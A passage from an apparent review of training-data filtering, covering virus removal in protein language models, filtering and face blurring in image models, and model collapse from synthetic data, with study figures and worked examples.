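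The team compared ESM3-open with an unfiltered model trained with the same amount of compute. On viral proteins, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations fell from 0.28 in the unfiltered model to 0.17 in ESM3-open. That is no better than the correlation achieved with a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about the particular protein. On other proteins it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Accuracy in predicting the three-dimensional structure of viral proteins fell less, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

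Evo 2 learns from DNA instead of proteins. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It produced only random DNA when prompted for human viruses, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* attributes its weak predictions on human viruses to this exclusion. But the size of the effect is unclear because nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

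### Twenty-three models and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues, a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the controlled experiment that Evo 2 lacks. They used the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model, and trained 23 versions from scratch with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered training set had 49.5 million sequences. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did, and more:

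| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team trained the four smaller model sizes on all five datasets, and the largest on only the unfiltered data and the datasets made with the two broadest filters. Every model trained for 150,000 steps, or about 315 billion tokens, with one amino acid per token. Removing every virus takes away less than 1% of the data, so having less to train on is hardly a concern here, unlike in the experiments with toxicity filters.

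The researchers tested the models on three tasks. One was the training task, predicting hidden amino acids, on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that the models had not seen. They measured loss in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. A model that gives each of the 20 amino acids equal probability has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

For the task of ranking mutations, they hid one position in a protein and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the new amino acid $b$ and the original $a$:

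$$\text{score} = \ln p(b) - \ln p(a)$$

Suppose the original amino acid is leucine and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, isoleucine 0.2 and proline 0.002. Changing leucine to isoleucine then scores −1.1 and changing it to proline scores −5.7, so the model ranks the proline mutation as much more harmful. The researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements from ProteinGym, a collection of 217 datasets, 31 of them on viral proteins. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

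The last task was predicting contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that touch when a protein folds, even if they are far apart in the chain. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to find contacts between amino acids at least 24 positions apart. For a protein of length $L$, the score is the share of the classifier's $L$ most confident predictions that are correct.

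### Larger models lose more

Removing all viruses made the models worse on viral proteins, and the damage grew with model size:

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss (nats) | Further rise when similar proteins go too | Change in viral mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.001 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
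| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 nats means the model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than before. The fall in mutation correlation was statistically significant only in the two largest models. The correlation for ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters, fell by 0.11, an amount between the falls for those two models. The largest model's contact prediction score on viral proteins dropped by 2.8 percentage points.

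On non-viral proteins, the filtered models' loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' at every size. Contact prediction improved slightly, by 0.6 points in the largest model. The improvement may be due to chance, because the team trained each model only once, and at 650 million parameters the change ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 points depending on the filter.

The averages could still hide some damage to non-viral proteins. More than four fifths of the sequences that the broadest filter removed were non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. These proteins make up about 4% of all non-viral sequences, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 120 of them. If the loss on those 120 rose by 0.1 nats, the average would rise by only 0.004 nats, well within the range the study reports as unchanged.

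The gap on viral proteins widens as the models grow because the filtered model, trained without viruses, learns much less about them than the unfiltered model does. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. The filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, although the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%). On non-viral mutations, the unfiltered model gained 0.232 and the filtered model gained 0.231, or 99% as much.

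Removing viruses from the training data does little harm to small protein models and more to larger ones. Language models trained without medical text showed the same pattern. Cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by about 119 to 1 in the database used to train the ESM models (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026, *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*), so a model with 8 million parameters probably uses nearly all of its capacity on the common proteins, whether or not its data include viruses. Models trained without viruses still improve a little on viral proteins as they grow, presumably because some rules apply to every protein.

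Longer training also widens the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on a second set of viral proteins by 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000. ESM-2's developers trained the original model for 500,000 steps, so the gap would probably be larger after a full training run.

### Retroviruses carried most of the loss

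A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that the filter had weakened the model on viruses in general. Maiwald and colleagues also split the viral test proteins into five groups. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses had these effects:

| Test proteins | Number | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
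| Viruses of eukaryotes other than humans | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human viruses not on biosecurity lists | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Listed pathogens, except influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The listed pathogens are those that governments put under export or laboratory controls, so they are the main targets of a safety filter. The filter raised the loss on them about a fifth as much as on unlisted human viruses, and it hardly changed the loss on influenza A.

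Most of the unlisted human virus proteins came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's total rise in loss on viral proteins.

The losses on the mutation tests were also concentrated in certain virus families. In the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus datasets, the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. It fell by 0.294 for flaviviruses, but there were only three datasets, so the true change could be zero. It fell by 0.018 on the nine datasets for influenza's family and by 0.010 on the five for Siphoviridae, a family of viruses that infect bacteria.

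By these figures, the retrovirus datasets, about a fifth of the viral total, accounted for just over half of the overall loss. Without them, the average fall would have been about 0.07 instead of 0.124. The average therefore depends heavily on which viruses laboratories choose to study. *ViroGym* (2026), a newer benchmark of viral proteins, notes that most of ProteinGym's data on viruses of eukaryotes come from influenza A, HIV and SARS-CoV-2. A collection with twice as many influenza datasets would have made the same filter look weaker.

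In the two largest models, the filter worsened predictions of a mutated viral protein's fitness (roughly, how well it functions) more than predictions of its stability. A likely reason is that the model can learn more about stability than about fitness from non-viral proteins.

### Which proteins a filter will damage

A filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned. Across 30 groups of viruses, nearly all families, the broadest filter tended to do more damage to predictions for groups whose proteins the largest unfiltered model predicted better (the rank correlation between the unfiltered loss and the damage was −0.52). That model predicted retroviruses best, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 for the next family. These losses mean it typically gave the correct amino acid a probability of about 35% in retroviruses and 19% in the next family.

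Bigot and colleagues found the same unevenness in ESMC, a newer protein model that did train on viruses. The share of human-virus proteins that the model predicted about as well as ordinary cellular ones rose from about 5% at 300 million parameters to 17% at 6 billion. It rose by roughly 60 percentage points for retroviruses and papillomaviruses but remained low for influenza's family.

They suggest that the model gets extra training on retroviral proteins because many of them have relatives in ordinary cells. This can't fully explain the result, because the filter that removed only viruses left those relatives in the training data, yet performance on retroviruses still fell most. The relatives were therefore a poor substitute for the viruses. Another possibility is that the database contains many variants of the same few retroviral proteins. It has about 12,700 retrovirus sequences, a large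 number for viruses with so few genes.

Training on one virus family also did little to improve predictions for the others. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only the human-infecting families or only the eukaryote-infecting ones, models with 650 million parameters got worse mostly on the removed families. A narrow filter can therefore have much of the effect of a broad one. Removing 0.11% of the data raised the average viral loss by 0.102 nats, and removing 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.161.

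The virus filters removed whole families, common and rare alike, so the greatest losses came where the model had learned the most. When names are masked, by contrast, little-known people probably disappear first, because partial masking leaves many mentions of celebrities in place.

A developer could predict a filter's effects by training an unfiltered model and checking which families it handles well. That model has to be large, because one with 8 million parameters would show little sign of the effect even for retroviruses. The prediction would also be rough, since a correlation of −0.52 leaves most of the variation between families unexplained. It may also go out of date as models grow. Influenza showed almost no loss, probably because unfiltered models are still poor at it. If larger models learn influenza as they learned retroviruses, the same filter will start to reduce performance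 on influenza too.

### What the filter costs medical research

Virologists use the abilities that these filters remove. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* used ESM-2, whose training data included the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein, to study mutations in that protein. It concluded that such models can help researchers understand new viruses. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a project that combined ESM-2 with data on how past variants spread and escaped antibodies, so that the model could learn how new mutations might affect immunity.

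The fall of 0.124 is therefore both the intended loss and a possible side effect. Maiwald and colleagues did not test vaccine or antiviral work, and they caution that their scores don't translate into a level of biological risk. Their results on non-viral proteins suggest that research on cancer or inherited disease would lose little. HIV research looks most vulnerable, since the retrovirus predictions had the most room to fall.

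Researchers could measure the loss directly by giving matched filtered and unfiltered models to people doing real tasks, such as choosing which HIV mutations to test for drug resistance, and counting how many useful candidates each model found. The comparison should include the other tools laboratories already have. On viral proteins, even the unfiltered version of ESM3 did worse than EVMutation, a simpler statistical model built from a protein's known relatives. A laboratory studying a well-known virus might therefore lose very little by using a filtered model. The loss could be greater early in an outbreak, because methods like EVMutation need many good related sequences, which *ViroGym* notes may not exist for new or rarely sampled viruses. But language models may not fill that gap yet. *ViroGym* cites an evaluation in which current models gave unreliable predictions for more than half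 of the viruses that the World Health Organization considers pandemic threats.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed viral sequences restored their average performance at every model size for less than $80 of computing, so a vaccine laboratory could undo the filter about as easily as an attacker could.

Some developers have chosen to keep viruses in their training data. In May 2026, the nonprofit Biohub released ESMC, the model in which Bigot and colleagues found the uneven learning, with up to 6 billion parameters. The model's documentation, *ESMC-6B-hf* (Biohub, 2026), mentions no removal of viruses. It describes evaluations for misuse before release and guardrails on Biohub's website that restrict requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins. This approach spares researchers the loss of viral knowledge, but the guardrails don't cover downloaded copies of the model.

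## Image models trained on filtered pictures and blurred faces

Unlike proteins, which are labelled with the organism they came from, pictures from the web have no such label to filter by, so developers of image models rely on classifiers to decide what to remove. Most of these models turn written prompts into pictures, which makes some side effects of filtering easy to see.

### Fewer women in DALL·E 2's training data

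In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The company wanted to remove sexual images and graphic violence. It wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a first classifier on them.

It then improved the classifiers in two ways. To reduce false alarms, it set the threshold so low that a classifier flagged nearly everything in its category along with a lot of harmless material, and people labelled the flagged images. To find what the classifiers missed, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and identified the violating images they tended to get wrong. People then labelled images from the full collection that looked similar to those.

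The final filters favoured recall over precision because OpenAI reasoned that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed didn't break the company's content rules.

To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two matched versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended, but it also drew fewer women for some neutral prompts. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

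OpenAI suspected that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations. After filtering, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in captions and "man" 6% less frequent, which supports the idea that the filters removed more pictures of women. Harm filters for text also tend to remove text that mentions women at a higher rate than text that mentions men.

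The change in captions looks too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If a dataset had equal numbers of captions with each word, these cuts would lower women's share only from 50% to 47.8%. The filters may have removed many more women in some contexts than in others, which an overall word count wouldn't show. Image generators also often exaggerate what is most typical for a prompt, so a small shift in the data could have a larger effect on the output. OpenAI didn't publish counts of the generated images, so it is hard to tell.

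### How reweighting works

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more influence in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal-sized samples of each. The weight of an image $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the training loss.

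Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of the pictures of men. Suppose also that the new classifier can distinguish only between pictures of women and pictures of men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 500 | 500 |
| Pictures after filtering | 430 | 470 |
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
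| Share after filtering | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Weight (share before ÷ share after) | 1.047 | 0.957 |
| Weighted total (pictures × weight) | 450 | 450 |

The weights restore the original balance without bringing back any of the removed pictures.

OpenAI worried that too powerful a classifier would learn the filter's exact rule. In the example, every surviving picture is one of 1,000 in the original data and one of 900 in the filtered data. A classifier that could identify exactly which pictures the filter removes would therefore give all the survivors the same weight, 0.9, and correct nothing. OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small image model so that it would pick up broad categories of picture.

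When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its output became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. The method only undoes the bias that the filter added, so a corrected model should still draw more male than female chief executives. It also can't restore kinds of picture that the filter removed completely, because it only changes how much the remaining pictures count in training.

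OpenAI also removed near-duplicates because its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images. This cut the dataset by almost a quarter. The company worried that it would lose useful variation, such as pictures of the same clock at different times, but human raters slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset. In a test with 50,000 training captions, that model never reproduced the matching image, whereas an earlier model had done so a few hundred times.

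### Unsafe pictures from a filtered dataset

OpenAI compared training with and without one filter, whereas *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of unsafe material in the training data. The team collected 7.94 million captioned pictures made by other image generators. The safety classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, for content such as nudity, violence, weapons or self-harm. The team then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets with different shares of flagged pictures, duplicating some flagged pictures to reach the higher shares.

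Each model generated images from 9,000 prompts requesting unsafe content and 1,000 harmless prompts, and LlavaGuard rated the images. The table also gives the rates after the team fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that four safety classifiers had rated safe.

| Training pictures | Flagged as unsafe | Unsafe output | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
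| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but the rate was already 16.6% with no flagged pictures in the training data. Nearly all of the unsafe output came from prompts designed to elicit it. On harmless prompts, every model's rate was around 1%, which is about the classifier's error rate.

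The share of unsafe pictures seems to matter more than their number. One of the models trained on 1 million pictures produced more unsafe output than the model trained on 8 million (26.2% against 20.6%), although both training sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures. All the models trained for equally long, so training on the smaller set also repeated each unsafe picture about eight times as often. To check whether this repetition caused the difference, the team doubled the training time of a model with 0.6% unsafe data, and its rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

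Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from prompts that seek unsafe content. That figure compares the filtered model with one trained on data that was 5% unsafe, a share the team reached by adding duplicates. The rate on these prompts was 22.8% for the model trained on the original data and 18.3% for the filtered model, a reduction of about 20%.

### Why a stricter filter helped so little

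The remaining 16.6% could be due to unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard had missed, so the team ran three more safety classifiers and dropped every picture that any of the four had flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the data but lowered the rate only to 13.6%.

Even that small improvement is uncertain. Part of it may have come from having fewer pictures, since with 769,000 pictures each, the rates were 15.3% with the ordinary filter and 13.8% with the strict one. Chance may also have played a part. When the team trained the 0% model five times from different random starting points, the average rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, though in another check two runs agreed almost exactly. The five-run figures may contain a mistake, because the first row and first column of the published table are identical for both models tested, which is very unlikely by chance.

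Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed can't account for much of the unsafe output. Only 1.0% of the pictures it passed were judged unsafe by at least two of the other three classifiers. The artificial training pictures don't explain the unsafe output either, since a model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web had a higher rate of it, 23.1%.

The team concludes that the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that can draw a kitchen knife, an angry man and red paint can already draw most of a violent scene. Language models can similarly work out harmful answers from harmless facts. The team's conclusion also fits the results by category. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures, but including those pictures raised the rate of weapon images by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and including it raised the rate of nude images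 by 1.8 points, perhaps because a model can't easily assemble a naked body from pictures of clothed ones.

The image generator also depends on a text encoder, a separately trained model that turns the prompt into numbers. The filtered model's unsafe rate was 14.7% with CLIP, a common encoder, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to discard unsafe concepts. Changing the encoder reduced unsafe output more than the extra filtering did.

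The increase after fine-tuning is the most worrying result for developers who rely on filtering. The rate of unsafe output from the model trained without flagged pictures rose by 8.7 points, and its advantage over the model trained on the original data shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, so the safety classifiers recognised unsafe content in more of them. If so, the models may have produced the same scenes before fine-tuning, but too poorly for the classifiers to recognise. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety in language models, but it does so by making them refuse fewer requests, and these image models were never trained to refuse.

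### What the quality scores cover

Friedrich and colleagues found no systematic loss of quality from filtering. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower score is better. The model trained on filtered data scored 28.1, against 27.9 for the model trained on the original data. The two models also scored about the same on how well their pictures matched the captions and how much people would probably like the pictures.

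This is good evidence that removing the most clearly unsafe 1.2% of pictures does little general harm. It is much weaker evidence about stricter filters, because the published quality scores don't include the model whose training set lost another 14.7%. None of the scores specifically measures whether the model draws people with the right number of limbs. A model that drew most scenes well but failed at people lying down could still have a good FID, since few of the test captions would describe that pose.

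### Distorted bodies in Stable Diffusion

Users of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights anyone can download, have complained about this kind of failure and often blame the removal of nudity from the training data. The best evidence comes from version 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022.

According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, Stability AI trained the model on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of web pictures. The company filtered the pictures with a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe, using a strict threshold of 0.1. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that a model shouldn't be able to draw both children and pornography, so the company had to prevent one of them (Fortune, 2022).

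The filter removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) said that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to generate good pictures of people. The company said that version 2.1 used a less aggressive filter and had "improved anatomy and hands".

The new filter was much less strict. The *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* on Hugging Face gives its threshold as 0.98, so it removed only pictures that the classifier was almost certain were unsafe. Stability AI trained the existing model on the resulting data for another 220,000 steps, which added about 16% to its original training.

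These statements make it fairly likely that the strict filter made version 2 worse at drawing people. They don't show how much worse, because version 2.1 also had more training and Stability AI published no measurements of anatomy. A fair test would have trained version 2 for the same 220,000 steps with the old threshold and compared the result with version 2.1. Comparing version 2 with version 1 is even less useful, because Stability AI also changed the text encoder.

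The filter's safety benefit was also limited. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) found that steering version 1.4 away from unsafe content during image generation worked better than version 2's filtering alone.

### The woman on the grass

The complaints returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* promised realistic hands and faces, but users soon posted pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. The best-known examples were pictures of women lying on grass.

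404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that many users blamed the model's problems on the removal of adult content. Justin Maier, head of the model-sharing site Civitai, had made the same argument about an earlier version, saying that a model that never learned to draw penises would also draw odd-looking fingers. The reporter didn't know whether filtering was the cause, and the model's developer didn't respond to a request for comment.

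*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Stability AI's paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes removing explicit content, pictures with low predicted aesthetic scores, and near-duplicates from the training data. In July, Stability AI acknowledged in its *License Update* problems with "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set", but did not explain why those poses were rare. The nudity filter could have removed many pictures of people lying down, but the aesthetic filter could also have contributed, or the original collection may have had few such pictures.

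Another possible cause is a change made to the model after training. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, a list of questions and answers, mentions "embedded safeguards" in addition to filtered data. It doesn't describe them, but some methods of removing nudity from a trained model make it worse at drawing bodies. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that one such method, SalUn, led a model to associate the whole human body with nudity.

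The company has confirmed that Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on too few examples of some poses, but nobody has publicly shown that the nudity filter was responsible. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reported that the company announced version 3.5 in October 2024 with a picture of a woman lying on grass. This shows that the fault could be fixed, but not what caused it.

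*No Safe Dose* doesn't contradict the complaints, because its main filter removed 1.2% of the pictures and left many people in the data, whereas version 2's filter mistakenly removed many pictures of ordinary people. Answering the question would require training matched models with several filter thresholds and having human raters check their pictures of people in common and unusual poses.

### Blurring every face in ImageNet

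Developers can also keep a picture and hide only the part that identifies someone. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) tested this with models that recognise objects. Only three of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet challenge are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people appear in the background of many other pictures. The researchers found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, 17% of the total.

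The researchers located the faces with Amazon's detection software and had crowdworkers correct the results. The software alone would have blurred many animals. In 50 pictures of gorillas, it marked 32 faces as human, and seven of these errors remained after the human check. They also wanted the check because face detectors, like name detectors, are known to work less well for some groups of people.

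"A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet" compares 15 kinds of model, each trained on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces and on pictures with a grey box over each face, with three runs for each version. Every model was tested on the same kind of picture it had trained on. Blurring lowered average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, from 70.0% to 69.4% (each rounded). Top-5 accuracy, the ImageNet challenge's official measure, counts a model as right if the correct category is among its five best guesses, and it fell by 0.4 points. Grey boxes, which hide more of the picture, lowered the two scores by 0.9 and 0.7 points.

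Losses were much larger than average for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.93 points for harmonicas, 8.71 for masks and 6.00 for snorkels. Faces covered between a quarter and a third of the area of these objects, so blurring a face often blurred the object too. More generally, accuracy fell by an average of 0.30 points in categories where blurring affected less than 1% of the picture, and by 4.04 points where it affected at least 8%.

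Some large changes in first-guess accuracy were misleading. When Yang and colleagues counted only the model's first guess, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of these pictures contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that the choice between them is almost arbitrary, and the models trained on blurred pictures happened to choose husky more often. Top-5 accuracy changed by less than half a point for both breeds, which suggests that the models could still recognise them.

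Because the test pictures were blurred too, these results don't show whether the models failed to learn something or the blur hid it during the test. Experiments that mask names in both training and test text have the same problem. The researchers' other tests are more informative because they involved fine-tuning the models for new tasks. Models that had started with blurred faces did about as well as ordinary ones at recognising objects and scenes. They were also as good at finding people in pictures, with an average precision of 84.8% against 84.4%, so they evidently didn't need to have learned from clear faces.

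The hardest test was recognising features of faces, such as smiles and glasses, after fine-tuning on 5,000 clear portraits. Two of the eight models did noticeably worse if they had been pretrained on images with blurred faces. AlexNet, for example, scored 50.7% instead of 55.5%. The other six did about as well or better. The researchers suggest that models learn general visual features from ImageNet and features specific to faces during fine-tuning.

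Masking names damaged a model's factual recall far more than blurring faces damaged object recognition, mainly because a question about a person usually depends on the name, while a chair can be recognised without seeing the face of the person sitting in it. But an image generator trained only on blurred faces would probably learn to draw people with blurred faces, and its developer would need clear portraits to correct it.

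## Replacing human text with text written by models

Replacing human text with generated text removes information, as blurring a face does, but it also adds patterns from the model that wrote it. Some developers use generated text for safety, such as SafeLM's rewritten pages or invented stories about well-behaved AI systems. Most use it because they don't have enough good human text or want text that is easier for models to learn from.

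### Rewriting, inventing and recycling

In rewriting, a generator model turns a real document into something such as a clear article or a list of questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, generators and source pages, and used the best combination to make FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

According to *AFCS* (2026), models that generate text from a source often leave out minor people and organisations, entries in lists and tables, and exact dates. *AFCS* also found that extracting the individual facts first and then generating text around them improved recall of less popular subjects on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

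A generator can also invent new text, such as a textbook chapter, from a topic or an outline. The facts then come mostly from what the generator learned in training, which has gaps and errors. Rewriting and inventing overlap, because a generator that is rewriting a document can add material from its training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns that a model trained on such text may be learning what the generator learned rather than what the document contained.

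Recycling means training a model on its own output, or an earlier model's, over several rounds. Some developers do this deliberately by fine-tuning a model on its own answers. It also happens by accident when a web crawl collects pages that older models wrote. Most of the alarm about synthetic data concerns recycling, in which small losses can build up from one round to the next.

### How a rare event disappears

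*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the problem with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 16% chance of including no 2. A model fitted to ten rolls without a 2 would give that number a probability of zero, and no later model trained only on its output could bring the 2 back.

Now take an event that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the real data, such as an unusual side effect in a collection of patient reports. Suppose that each generation of model trains only on 1,000 samples from the one before and copies their frequencies perfectly. The chance that none of the first 1,000 samples contains the event is

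$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

If the event does appear, it may appear once, twice or more often, and each copy gives rise to about one copy on average in the next generation. If $v_t$ is the chance that the event has vanished after $t$ generations, then to a good approximation

$$v_{t+1} = e^{\,v_t - 1}, \qquad v_0 = 0.$$

This gives 37% after one generation, 53% after two, 63% after three and 84% after ten.

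After three generations, the event survives in only 37% of runs, but in those it appears about 2.7 times per 1,000 samples, so its average frequency across all runs is still 1 per 1,000 (0.37 × 2.7 ≈ 1). Someone who averaged over many such chains of models would find the right frequency, even though most of the models could never produce the event.

With 1,000 times as many samples, an event with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would be safe for a very long time, but one with a frequency of 1 in a million would be as likely to disappear as the more common event was with the smaller sample. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analysed simple distributions and concluded that forgetting takes a long time when there are many samples. In a training set of trillions of tokens, chance alone threatens only the facts that appear a handful of times.

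Real models don't copy frequencies perfectly, and developers often configure them to avoid improbable words when generating text. Rare events then disappear much faster, because the generation method excludes them.

### Why keeping real data prevents permanent loss

A lost event stays lost only if nothing outside the chain can bring it back. Suppose that a share $\gamma$ of each generation's training data is a fresh sample of real data and the rest comes from the previous model. If the event's true frequency is $q_0$ and its current frequency is $q_t$, its expected frequency in the next training set is

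$$\gamma q_0 + (1-\gamma)\,q_t.$$

This is more than zero even when $q_t$ is zero. If 100 of 1,000 samples are real, an event with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance of returning in each generation after it vanishes.

A developer with no fresh data can keep the original data and add generated samples to it. If the original 1,000 samples contain the event once, and none of the next three batches of 1,000 generated samples contains it, its frequency falls to 1 in 4,000. The frequency can't reach zero, so a later model may still generate the event. But keeping the original data doesn't help in the 37% of cases in which the first 1,000 real samples didn't include the event.

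### Collapse in a small language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by models pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the distribution, and by late collapse its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They prove that in the simple case above, with no real data after the start, one outcome eventually takes over, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its original share.

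Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every passage, then fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34 on held-out articles. After repeated rounds with no real data, perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each round, perplexity worsened only slightly, though they also trained those models for longer.

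Given one prompt about English church architecture, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant passage. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition during generation did not fix the problem, and perplexity doubled.

Two features of the experiment probably made the models collapse faster than they would in practice. Shumailov and colleagues replaced all or nearly all of the data in every round, which no large developer is known to do. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling from everything the model might write. This favours common phrasings from the first round.

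### Accumulating data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that a realistic experiment should add generated text to the existing data rather than replace it, because old web pages remain online when new ones appear. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then trained each new model from scratch, either on the previous model's stories alone or on the original collection plus all the stories generated so far.

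Loss rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. This held for every model size and both sampling settings. Accumulation also gave the models more text to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same rate but was entirely synthetic. Loss still rose, though more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation came partly from keeping the original stories.

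A simple mathematical model explains the pattern. Fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data, use it to generate new noisy data, and repeat. Call the first fit's error, beyond unavoidable noise, one unit. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another unit. If batches accumulate, the new batch in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so it adds at most $1/i^2$ units:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

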